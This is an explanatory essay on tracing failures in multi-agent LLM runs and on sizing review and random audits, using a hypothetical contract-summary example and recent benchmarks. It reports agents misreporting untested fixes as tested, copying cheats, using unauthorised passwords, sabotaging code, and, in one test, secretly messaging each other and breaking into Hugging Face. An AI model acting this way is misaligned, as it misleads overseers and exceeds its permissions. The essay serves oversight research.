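A wrong figure is usually easy to correct once noticed. Finding out why the run produced it, which researchers call failure attribution, takes much longer, but it matters because the same cause may have spoiled other figures that nobody has noticed. Failure attribution requires a complete record of the run, links showing which earlier messages each step relied on, and a test of whether correcting one step would have changed the outcome.

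### One wrong figure, from the summary back to the brief

Suppose the summary gives the exit fee in contract 24 as $30,000. The company ends the contract and receives a bill for $120,000, so the director asks an engineer to find out what happened. The engineer works backwards:

1. The sentence in the summary links to the fifth subagent's report, which also gives $30,000. The synthesizer copied the figure correctly.
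2. A verifier compared that report with the contract's exit clause, found $30,000 in both and approved it.
3. The subagent's record shows that it read the whole clause, which sets the fee at $30,000 for each site the supplier serves. A schedule at the back of the contract lists four sites. The subagent left out "for each site".
4. The brief told the subagent to give every exit fee as a single amount, copied from the clause.
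5. The director had asked what the company could owe. The lead agent turned this into a question about which amount the clause contains.

All eight subagents received the same instruction in the brief, so the engineer should now check the other 39 contracts for fees charged per site, per user or per month. With only the summary and the reports, the engineer would have blamed the fifth subagent and looked no further.

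To test this explanation, the engineer can return the run to just before the subagent started, correct the brief and let the run continue. One good result proves little, because agents behave differently from run to run. If the fee is wrong in nine out of ten repeats with the old brief and in one out of ten with the new one, the brief probably made the difference. But other corrections might also have worked, such as adding "for each site" to the report or having the verifier read the schedule.

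### MAST and Who&When

Two projects from 2025 laid the groundwork for this research. One, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), presents MAST, a taxonomy of failures developed through close analysis of 150 records. MAST sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faults in the system's specification or design, misalignment between agents, and faulty checking of results. The project also released more than 1,600 labelled records from seven multi-agent frameworks. The labels are useful for counting failures, but an engineer can't tell from a label such as "incorrect verification" where the error began.

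Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tried to locate the error. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 systems, each labelled with the agent and step responsible. They call a step decisive if replacing it with a correct one, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. When several steps qualify, they choose the earliest:

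*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

Here *τ* is the original run, *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run with step *t* corrected, and *Z* is 1 for failure and 0 for success.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% in identifying the step.

### What complete records add

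Who&When records what the agents wrote but often omits what they had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with every agent's full input, along with working copies of the systems that produced them. Those systems are CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task; Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under an orchestrator; and SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components.

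Agents that browsed the web, edited code or did other practical work caused roughly half of the failures. Planners and orchestrators caused 18% to 29%, depending on the system. The decisive steps mostly came early in Magentic-One and SWE-Agent runs but were spread throughout CaptainAgent runs.

The table shows how often an automatic investigator running on GPT-4o identified the right agent and step. The investigator could search the record and had the correct answer to the original task.

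| Material available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

When the investigator had the full record but not the correct answer, its accuracy fell to 59% for identifying the agent at fault and 26% for identifying the step. In Magentic-One, it found 8% of the errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third, probably because an early planning mistake often has no visible effect until much later.

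The reruns were a limited version of the engineer's test. The investigator chose up to three suspect steps, changed the input at each one to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake, and watched the next three steps. Because it stopped there, it could tell whether the agent's behaviour improved but not whether the final answer would have been right.

### Ignored evidence in 95 failed runs

Identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure doesn't show how the error spread or what could have stopped it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined both in 95 failed runs from six systems, 88 taken from Who&When and seven from the MAST project. A separate instance of Claude read the complete record of each run, found the earliest fault that led to the failure, and listed every recorded point where later work reused it.

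The typical fault entered 18% of the way through a run and passed through five such hops before the failure became visible. In 68 runs (72%), the record already contained evidence that contradicted the error. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

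Noticing a problem didn't help much either. In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged something wrong, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator noticed that the agents were stuck in a loop and chose a new action, but kept the false belief that had caused it.

The two systems that supplied most of the runs failed in different ways:

| | Magentic-One (29 runs) | CaptainAgent (59 runs) |
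|---|---|---|
| Began with an invented fact or result | 7% | 39% |
| Began with a garbled or substituted task | 0% | 20% |
| Contained evidence against the error | 90% | 64% |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |
| Median steps from fault to visible failure | 18 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which controls could have detected each error and acted on it. Several controls could apply to the same run, but Claude named only one as the most direct.

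| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agents didn't use | 74% | 11 runs |
| A task definition with limits, fixed before work starts | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 43% | 17 runs |
| A rule that stops stalled or repetitive work | 40% | 14 runs |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
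| Human review | 33% | None |

Requiring a source was most useful against invented facts, because the system could have refused to store them. A fixed task definition would suit the CaptainAgent runs in which the manager passed on the wrong task. Restoring an agent to its state before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

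One of the MAST records shows how an error can grow through a handoff. An agent had to test a repair to a slider in a plotting program, but its test only opened a window that someone had to operate by hand. In its report, the agent described the steps, concluded that the problem was solved, and added that the output was "just an example". The planner ended the task and stated that the repair had been tested. An engineer reading only the planner's message would believe that a test had taken place.

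These findings depend heavily on Claude's judgement. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often human annotators would agree with it, and they didn't run the systems with the proposed controls. They also studied only failed runs. Successful runs may contain plenty of contradictory evidence too, and a judge that reacted to all of it could raise many false alarms.

### Better methods and longer runs

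Newer methods find the faulty step more often. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through the map and chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have prevented the failure.

In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, another compared it with a second ranking, and the team answered that five films appeared in both top tens. The correct number was six. The table had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent left it out and included the eleventh-place film instead. DeFA identified the comparison as the faulty step by connecting the table, the comparison and the answer.

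With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the agent at fault in 72.3% of Who&When runs and the exact step in 52.7%. The three methods from the original Who&When study found the step in 18% to 32% of runs with the same model, so newer models probably explain only part of the improvement since 2025.

Runs in Who&When average only 22 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, in which the original error came a median of 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent treated nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights, and a later check corrected the food budget but left the hotel cost wrong. The best method found the exact step of the original error in 24.1% of all runs. On a sample of 200, the same method reached 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. An engineer could use such a method to choose where to start reading, but would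 need to check its answer.

High scores for finding planted errors are less convincing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark in which researchers had inserted a mistake into each run. In one group of runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the planted error. A program that simply picked the last step with any reasoning, ignoring what the reasoning said, was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these runs scored at least as well, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

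### Failures without a single culprit

Even people who read the full record often disagree about the cause. In the LongRCA work, two annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Some answers that benchmarks count as wrong may therefore be reasonable. The paper instead ranks steps by the share of experts who consider them faulty, which would give an engineer several places to look.

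The answer also depends on the rule used to identify the cause. Who&When uses the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the result, which for contract 24 would be the brief. TraceElephant uses the point at which failure became unavoidable. If the verifier's job included checking what the company would actually owe, that point would be when the verifier missed the last chance to correct the figure. The company should probably fix both the brief and the verifier's check.

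Blaming an agent can also hide a fault in the surrounding software. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of Who&When's 58 Magentic-One runs ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request and stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, Who&When labels an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web browser, as the cause of the failure. Some of these agents may well have made mistakes earlier, but correcting those mistakes wouldn't have prevented the crash.

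Parallel work adds a difficulty that these benchmarks barely cover. Who&When and TraceElephant assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so "earliest" has a clear meaning. When eight subagents work at once, the order of their actions often doesn't show what caused an error. In a cross-part error, such as the missed link between contracts 7 and 31, neither subagent took a faulty step, so the engineer has to look at how the lead agent divided the contracts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST comes from systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace, and that some of its failures don't arise when each agent has its own context. Li and colleagues did draw their categories of coordination failure from parallel coding agents, but they describe what went wrong without testing which correction would have saved the run.

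Much of the evidence is also old. Who&When's automatically assembled teams ran on GPT-4o, and Cemri and colleagues studied models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Current agents may make different mistakes, so Wang and colleagues' percentages are a poor guide to how often each kind of fault occurs today.

### What to record before anything fails

A system that saves detailed records only after an error message would miss most failures. In tests described in *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures produced no such message, only a plausible answer that turned out to be unusable. The company therefore has to record every run from the start. For the contract run, it should keep:

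- the director's original request and every version of the plan;
- the exact input to each model call, including the brief, earlier messages and any text the software added;
- each tool call with its settings and raw result, including failed attempts;
- every report, every verifier's decision and the version of the text it checked;
- links from each figure in the summary to the report and contract clause behind it;
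- crashes, timeouts and whether an agent or the software produced the final text;
- the model versions, settings and source files needed to rerun a step.

Collecting most of this doesn't require rebuilding the agents. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and their models to save every request and reply. Recording the links takes more work, because a list of messages in time order doesn't show which ones an agent used. A claim that somebody tested or checked something should also link to the record of that test or check, so that readers don't mistake an example for a result.

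Records from successful runs are useful for comparison, because an odd step that appears just as often in them as in failed runs probably isn't the cause. But full inputs contain the company's contracts and perhaps personal data, so the company needs to limit who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

Wang and colleagues warn that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. An engineer investigating contract 24 should therefore rerun the subagent in an isolated copy of the system, where it can read the contract again but can't send the supplier a second notice of termination.

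## How much review is needed as agents multiply

The company already owes $120,000 by the time an engineer traces the exit fee in contract 24. A lawyer who read the contract before the director relied on the summary could have caught the mistake. A company might be able to check all the work of eight subagents this way, but with 1,000 it has to choose what to check. The number of checks it needs depends on what it wants to find out.

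### Three purposes of review

If the director only wants to know whether the error rate is acceptable, a random sample of fixed size is enough. If 5% of the findings are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen findings are all correct is about 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at *n* = 59. So 59 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one error, whether the run produced 2,000 findings or two million. If only 1% of findings are wrong, the reviewer needs 299 checks for the same chance.

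The reviewer has to sample individual findings, not whole reports. Suppose the contract run's eight reports contain 160 findings, and eight findings are wrong, all from one subagent. Reading two reports covers 40 findings but has only a 25% chance of including the bad report. Forty findings drawn at random from the whole run have a 91% chance of including at least one error.

Finding the particular parts that are wrong takes much more review. If two of the 40 contracts are wrong and a lawyer checks eight, the chance of missing both is (32 × 31) / (40 × 39), or 64%. The lawyer would have to check 31 contracts for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong one, and 39 for a 95% chance of finding both. If two of 400 contracts were wrong, the same chance of finding at least one would take 311 checks, so the amount of review needed grows with the amount of work being reviewed.

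Cross-part errors grow fastest, because *n* subagents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The table compares the contract run with a larger run with the same number of findings per subagent.

| Purpose | 8 subagents, 160 findings | 100 subagents, 2,000 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Have a 95% chance of meeting an error if 5% of findings are wrong | 49 findings | 58 findings |
| Find every wrong finding | 160 findings | 2,000 findings |
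| Compare every pair of reports | 28 pairs | 4,950 pairs |

The first row is slightly below 59 because a sample of a given size covers a larger share of a small run. Random sampling hardly helps with the last row. If only one of the 780 pairs of contracts contains an override, a random sample of 59 pairs has less than an 8% chance of including it. Comparing only contracts from the same supplier works better, because 20 suppliers with two contracts each leave only 20 pairs to check.

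These figures all assume that a reviewer spots every error in the work they check. If a reviewer notices only half of the errors, the sample of 59 has to grow to 119. A reviewer who checks 31 of the 40 contracts then has a 63% chance of finding at least one of the two errors, and one who checks all 40 has a 75% chance.

### When one check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself if its cost is less than

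chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided.

Suppose a finding has a 2% chance of being wrong, a lawyer's check would catch the error 90% of the time, and catching it would save $10,000. The check is then worth up to 0.02 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $180. If catching the error would save $1 million, as it might for the unlimited liability in contract 27, the check is worth up to $18,000.

A check's benefit is only the loss it can prevent. Contract 24 sets a fee of $120,000 regardless of the summary, so the check would have saved the difference in cost between paying that fee and what the director would have done instead, such as letting the contract run out. False alarms count against the check, because somebody has to look into each one.

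The same rule explains why programs should check everything while people check little. An automatic check that costs one cent and catches half of the errors is worth running on a finding with a 2% chance of error whenever catching the error would save more than one dollar. A person's time costs more, so the expected saving has to be larger to justify a human check. The loss from an error is usually easier to guess than the error rate or the share of errors a check catches, which both have to come from a sample that somebody has checked carefully.

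### Why close votes may be the wrong ones to check

When several agents do the same part of a task and vote on the answer, an overseer might save effort by checking only the close votes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) tests this idea with a mathematical model. Nine workers vote yes or no, and each is wrong 20% of the time in ordinary cases. In 10% of cases, they share a cause of error, such as a bad source, and most of them are wrong. A verifier that errs 2% of the time can replace the majority's answer with its own.

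How badly the shared cause misleads the workers determines whether close votes are the right ones to check. The table gives the chance, calculated from the model, that the majority is wrong for each vote split.

| Vote | Shared cause misleads 80% of workers | Shared cause misleads 90% of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26% | 21% |
| 6–3 | 11% | 4% |
| 7–2 | 10% | 6% |
| 8–1 | 10% | 12% |
| 9–0 | 10% | 24% |

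In the first case, close votes are the most likely to be wrong. Checking the 5–4 and 6–3 votes, about a quarter of all cases, lowers the overall error rate from 11.57% to 7.93%. Checking the same number of cases at random lowers it only to 9.06%.

In the second case, a unanimous vote is the most suspicious, as it was when five agents relied on an out-of-date summary. Checking close votes leaves an error rate of 9.98%, worse than the 9.41% from random checks. The best plan with the same number of checks covers every unanimous vote, every 5–4 vote and a few 8–1 votes, and lowers the error rate to 6.73%.

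A verifier that relies on the same bad source can undo the benefit of checking. If it is always wrong when the shared cause is present, checking every case in the first scenario leaves an error rate of 11.80%, slightly higher than with no checks.

These votes are synthetic, and an overseer would struggle to measure the small change from 80% to 90% that reverses the advice. Among the real models in Kohli's panel, split votes were wrong far more often than unanimous ones, so checking close votes would have been sensible. Krishnamaneni advises teams to test this themselves by sampling cases at every level of agreement and comparing them with trusted answers. In the contract run, that means having a lawyer read some of the clauses on which all the agents agreed.

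### Choosing which steps to verify

When subagents do different parts of a task, there are no votes to compare, so an overseer has to choose which steps to review by their position in the run. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured which steps do the most damage when they go wrong. They tested more than 100 workflows that a model had planned for reasoning, maths and programming tasks. In each test they damaged one step by changing its instructions, removing some of the earlier context or replacing its output with a faulty one. Then they ran the remaining steps and recorded how much worse the final answer became.

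Errors in the last step did the most harm, because no later step could correct them. Errors in the first step were the next most harmful, since a misread instruction affects everything that follows. Errors in the middle steps did the least harm, although they did more in steps that combined many inputs. The number of later steps that used a result had little effect on how much harm an error did.

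The resulting rule is to check the final step, then the first step, and to use any remaining checks on the steps with the most inputs. In the contract run, the overseer would check the summary, then the plan, then the individual reports. With the same number of checks, this order gave more accurate results than random or evenly spaced checks.

Sherlock also chooses the kind of verifier for each step. It scores a verifier by the accuracy it adds minus its cost times a user-set weight, which is another form of the cost rule. Some verifiers multiplied the cost of a step by up to 53, but the more expensive ones weren't always better, and some lowered accuracy. To save time, Sherlock starts later steps while the verifier is still working and restarts them if the verifier changes the answer substantially. The system raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% compared with using no verifiers.

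The steps ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was already old, so these gains are weak evidence about current agents. Giving middle steps low priority may also be wrong for split work. A later step in a maths problem can expose an earlier mistake, but nobody reads contract 15 again after its subagent has finished.

### Questions with known answers

Requesters on crowdsourcing sites had to estimate how careful their workers were, and many did this by mixing the real questions with ones whose answers they already knew. Workers couldn't tell which questions were planted. If a worker got too many of them wrong, the requester rejected the work or gave that worker's other answers less weight.

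A few planted questions can catch most workers who guess. If a requester plants ten yes-or-no questions and requires eight correct answers, a worker who guesses passes about 5% of the time. A careful worker who is right 90% of the time fails about 7% of the time. Planted questions stop working once workers recognise them, which can happen when the requester reuses them and workers tell each other about them.

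The company could have its lawyer write contracts with an exit fee charged per site and plant one in each subagent's batch. A program would remove them before anyone added up the liabilities. When people are tested this way, the results mainly separate good workers from bad ones. Eight subagents running on the same model with similar briefs differ much less, so their results would mostly measure the model and the brief. If all eight reported the fee for a single site, the company would know about the fault behind contract 24 before it received a bill.

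Verifiers can be tested the same way, by planting errors in reports. This gives an estimate of the chance of catching an error, which is used in the cost rule. Small tests give only rough estimates, though. If a verifier catches 18 of 20 planted errors, its true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than a model's own, and a model that recognises a test may work more carefully than usual.

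### Random audits and deliberate misconduct

Audits can deter misconduct or detect it, and the two require different conditions. Suppose a crowd worker saves ten cents' worth of effort by guessing but would lose $2 in pay if caught. Guessing stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds 5%. Deterrence works only if the worker knows that audits happen, can't predict which tasks the requester will audit, and cares about the penalty.

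The last condition is doubtful for a subagent, which earns nothing and usually stops running when it hands in its report. Mentioning an audit may still help, since fewer of the agents in Vaid's study copied a cheat when the record showed that an audit had penalised it. But most still copied it, so a company shouldn't count on audits to deter cheating.

The chance of detecting misconduct depends on how often it happens and whether the audited material shows it, not on what the agent cares about. If one subagent in a run of 100 uses a password it had no right to use, an auditor who reads ten randomly chosen records in full has a 10% chance of finding it. If one subagent does this in each of 50 runs, and every run is audited the same way, the chance that at least one audit finds it is 99.5%. Random audits are therefore much more likely to reveal repeated misconduct than a single act. For an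 act that could do serious harm even once, the company needs to block it in software or have a program scan every record for it.

An auditor should choose the records after the subagents finish, using a random draw that no agent can see in advance. If the company audits only large contracts, an agent could skip steps on small ones with little risk of being caught. The auditor also has to read the full records, not just the reports.

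### What people catch when they review agents

People often miss errors even when overseeing one agent on a small task. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions.

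The participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

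A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. When a task with a hidden defect came right after one where the checks had failed, participants caught 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The samples are small, and across all the tasks participants caught about as many defects before a visible failure as after one. If the effect is real, a reviewer who reads a long series of correct reports will be less likely to catch the next wrong one.

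Records of real code reviews suggest the same. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that agents had proposed to open-source projects in 2025. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same months. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The study could not rule this out because it had no direct measure of code quality.

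Many agent-written changes get no review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in projects that merged some of these changes without review, 69% of changes to tests, 41% of changes that reorganised code and 25% of bug fixes went unreviewed. This suggests that developers save their attention for changes they consider risky. Leaving tests unreviewed could be a mistake, because every later automatic check relies on them. The share of agent-written changes that nobody reviewed fell over time.

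Warnings don't solve the problem either. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor showed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### The dispute over large agent teams

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) concludes that large swarms of agents should be illegal. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, thinks agents need a person in the loop and that people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten". One example is an OpenAI test in which 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Another is the Navier–Stokes run, where OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its agents had accessed the data of a researcher close to a solution.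 Some researchers at Google DeepMind expect agents to monitor one another, but Davenport wants people to do it.

In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) takes nearly the opposite view and tells programmers to stop reading code. In Bronsdon's own workflow, one agent writes a change and runs automatic checks, and agents from other model families review it. A lead model verifies their findings, repeats the checks on the final version and decides whether to merge it. Bronsdon handles exceptions and decisions that need human judgement. The advice excludes code whose failure could threaten lives or critical infrastructure.

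Davenport offers no measurement for the limit of ten, and the available evidence suggests it is generous. Most of the 14 experienced developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed ran two to four agents at once. In a separate test, 16 developers ran an average peak of 2.3 agents, or 3.3 with a dashboard that showed which agents needed help. Long and colleagues also cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about five. At those rates, a person can't keep up with the full output of even one agent.

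Limiting the number of agents would therefore not ensure that people understood what the agents were doing. The contract run has only eight subagents, and the director reads none of their records. Using 40 subagents with one contract each would leave the same 40 contracts to check. More agents create more pairs to compare and more chances for misconduct to spread, so a limit could still reduce some risks. But restricting what agents can access would address the Hugging Face break-in more directly, and a computer could check the Navier–Stokes proof however many agents had worked on it. Checking the proof couldn't establish whose data the agents had used, which supports Davenport's concern about behaviour.

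The evidence on human reviewers favours Bronsdon's approach. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues more broadly that compulsory human review of agents' code creates an appearance of safety while delaying the work. Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which somebody is legally responsible. The position paper reports no new experiment, and evidence that people miss many defects doesn't show that agents miss fewer.

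Handling only exceptions also depends on the agents recognising them, and their ability to do so can vary. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records and looked for the cheapest way to reach a set level of reliability by sending some answers to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. These figures assume a level of clinician accuracy that the study didn't measure.

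If an agent misreads a clause and the reviewing agents misread it the same way, nobody raises an exception. Bronsdon uses different model families to reduce this risk but acknowledges that they can still make the same mistake. Programmers can also run tests on their code, but few tests exist for a liability summary, so a company that adopted Bronsdon's method for contracts would have less protection than a programmer.

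### Layers of review and their weak point

For very large runs, a common proposal is to review in layers. Programs check everything, verifiers check the reports, other verifiers check groups of those results, and a person deals with what remains. If each reviewer handles ten reports, 1,000 subagents need 100 verifiers in the first layer and ten in the second, and the person reads ten reports. With 10,000 subagents, the person still reads ten reports, but the run needs a third layer of verifiers.

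Suppose such a run contains 20 errors and each layer of verifiers catches 80% of the errors that reach it. The first layer would leave four and the second about one. The second layer can achieve this only if it can see what the first one missed. If it receives a summary that omits the relevant clause, or tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the first layer, all four errors may reach the person, who has even less information about them than the verifiers had.

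Even a simple vote can change when lead agents summarize it. In another part of Krishnamaneni's model, three lead agents each collect three votes and report only the majority result. If the yes–no votes in the groups are 2–1, 2–1 and 0–3, two of the three leads report yes, although five of the nine workers voted no. Passing on the vote counts instead of the winner avoids this.

Better summaries can make reviewers feel more informed without making their reviews more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people found errors faster with a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They also became more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. With the dashboard that Long and colleagues tested, developers finished 63% more tasks per minute and knew much better which agents needed attention, but they didn't feel significantly more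 in control or more successful at redirecting agents. One said the tool meant "giving up my internal representation" of the work. The test involved no code review, so the faster work may have contained more defects.

The person at the top therefore needs a way to check the work behind the summaries. A program that the lead agent can't influence could pick findings at random from the final text and open the contract, the subagent's record and every verifier's decision for each. Most of these findings should be ones that no layer flagged, because flagged findings already get attention. If the director's lawyer checks 59 unflagged findings and all are correct, probably fewer than one in 20 unflagged findings are wrong. If the lawyer finds an error, the company has a reason to search the rest for the same mistake.
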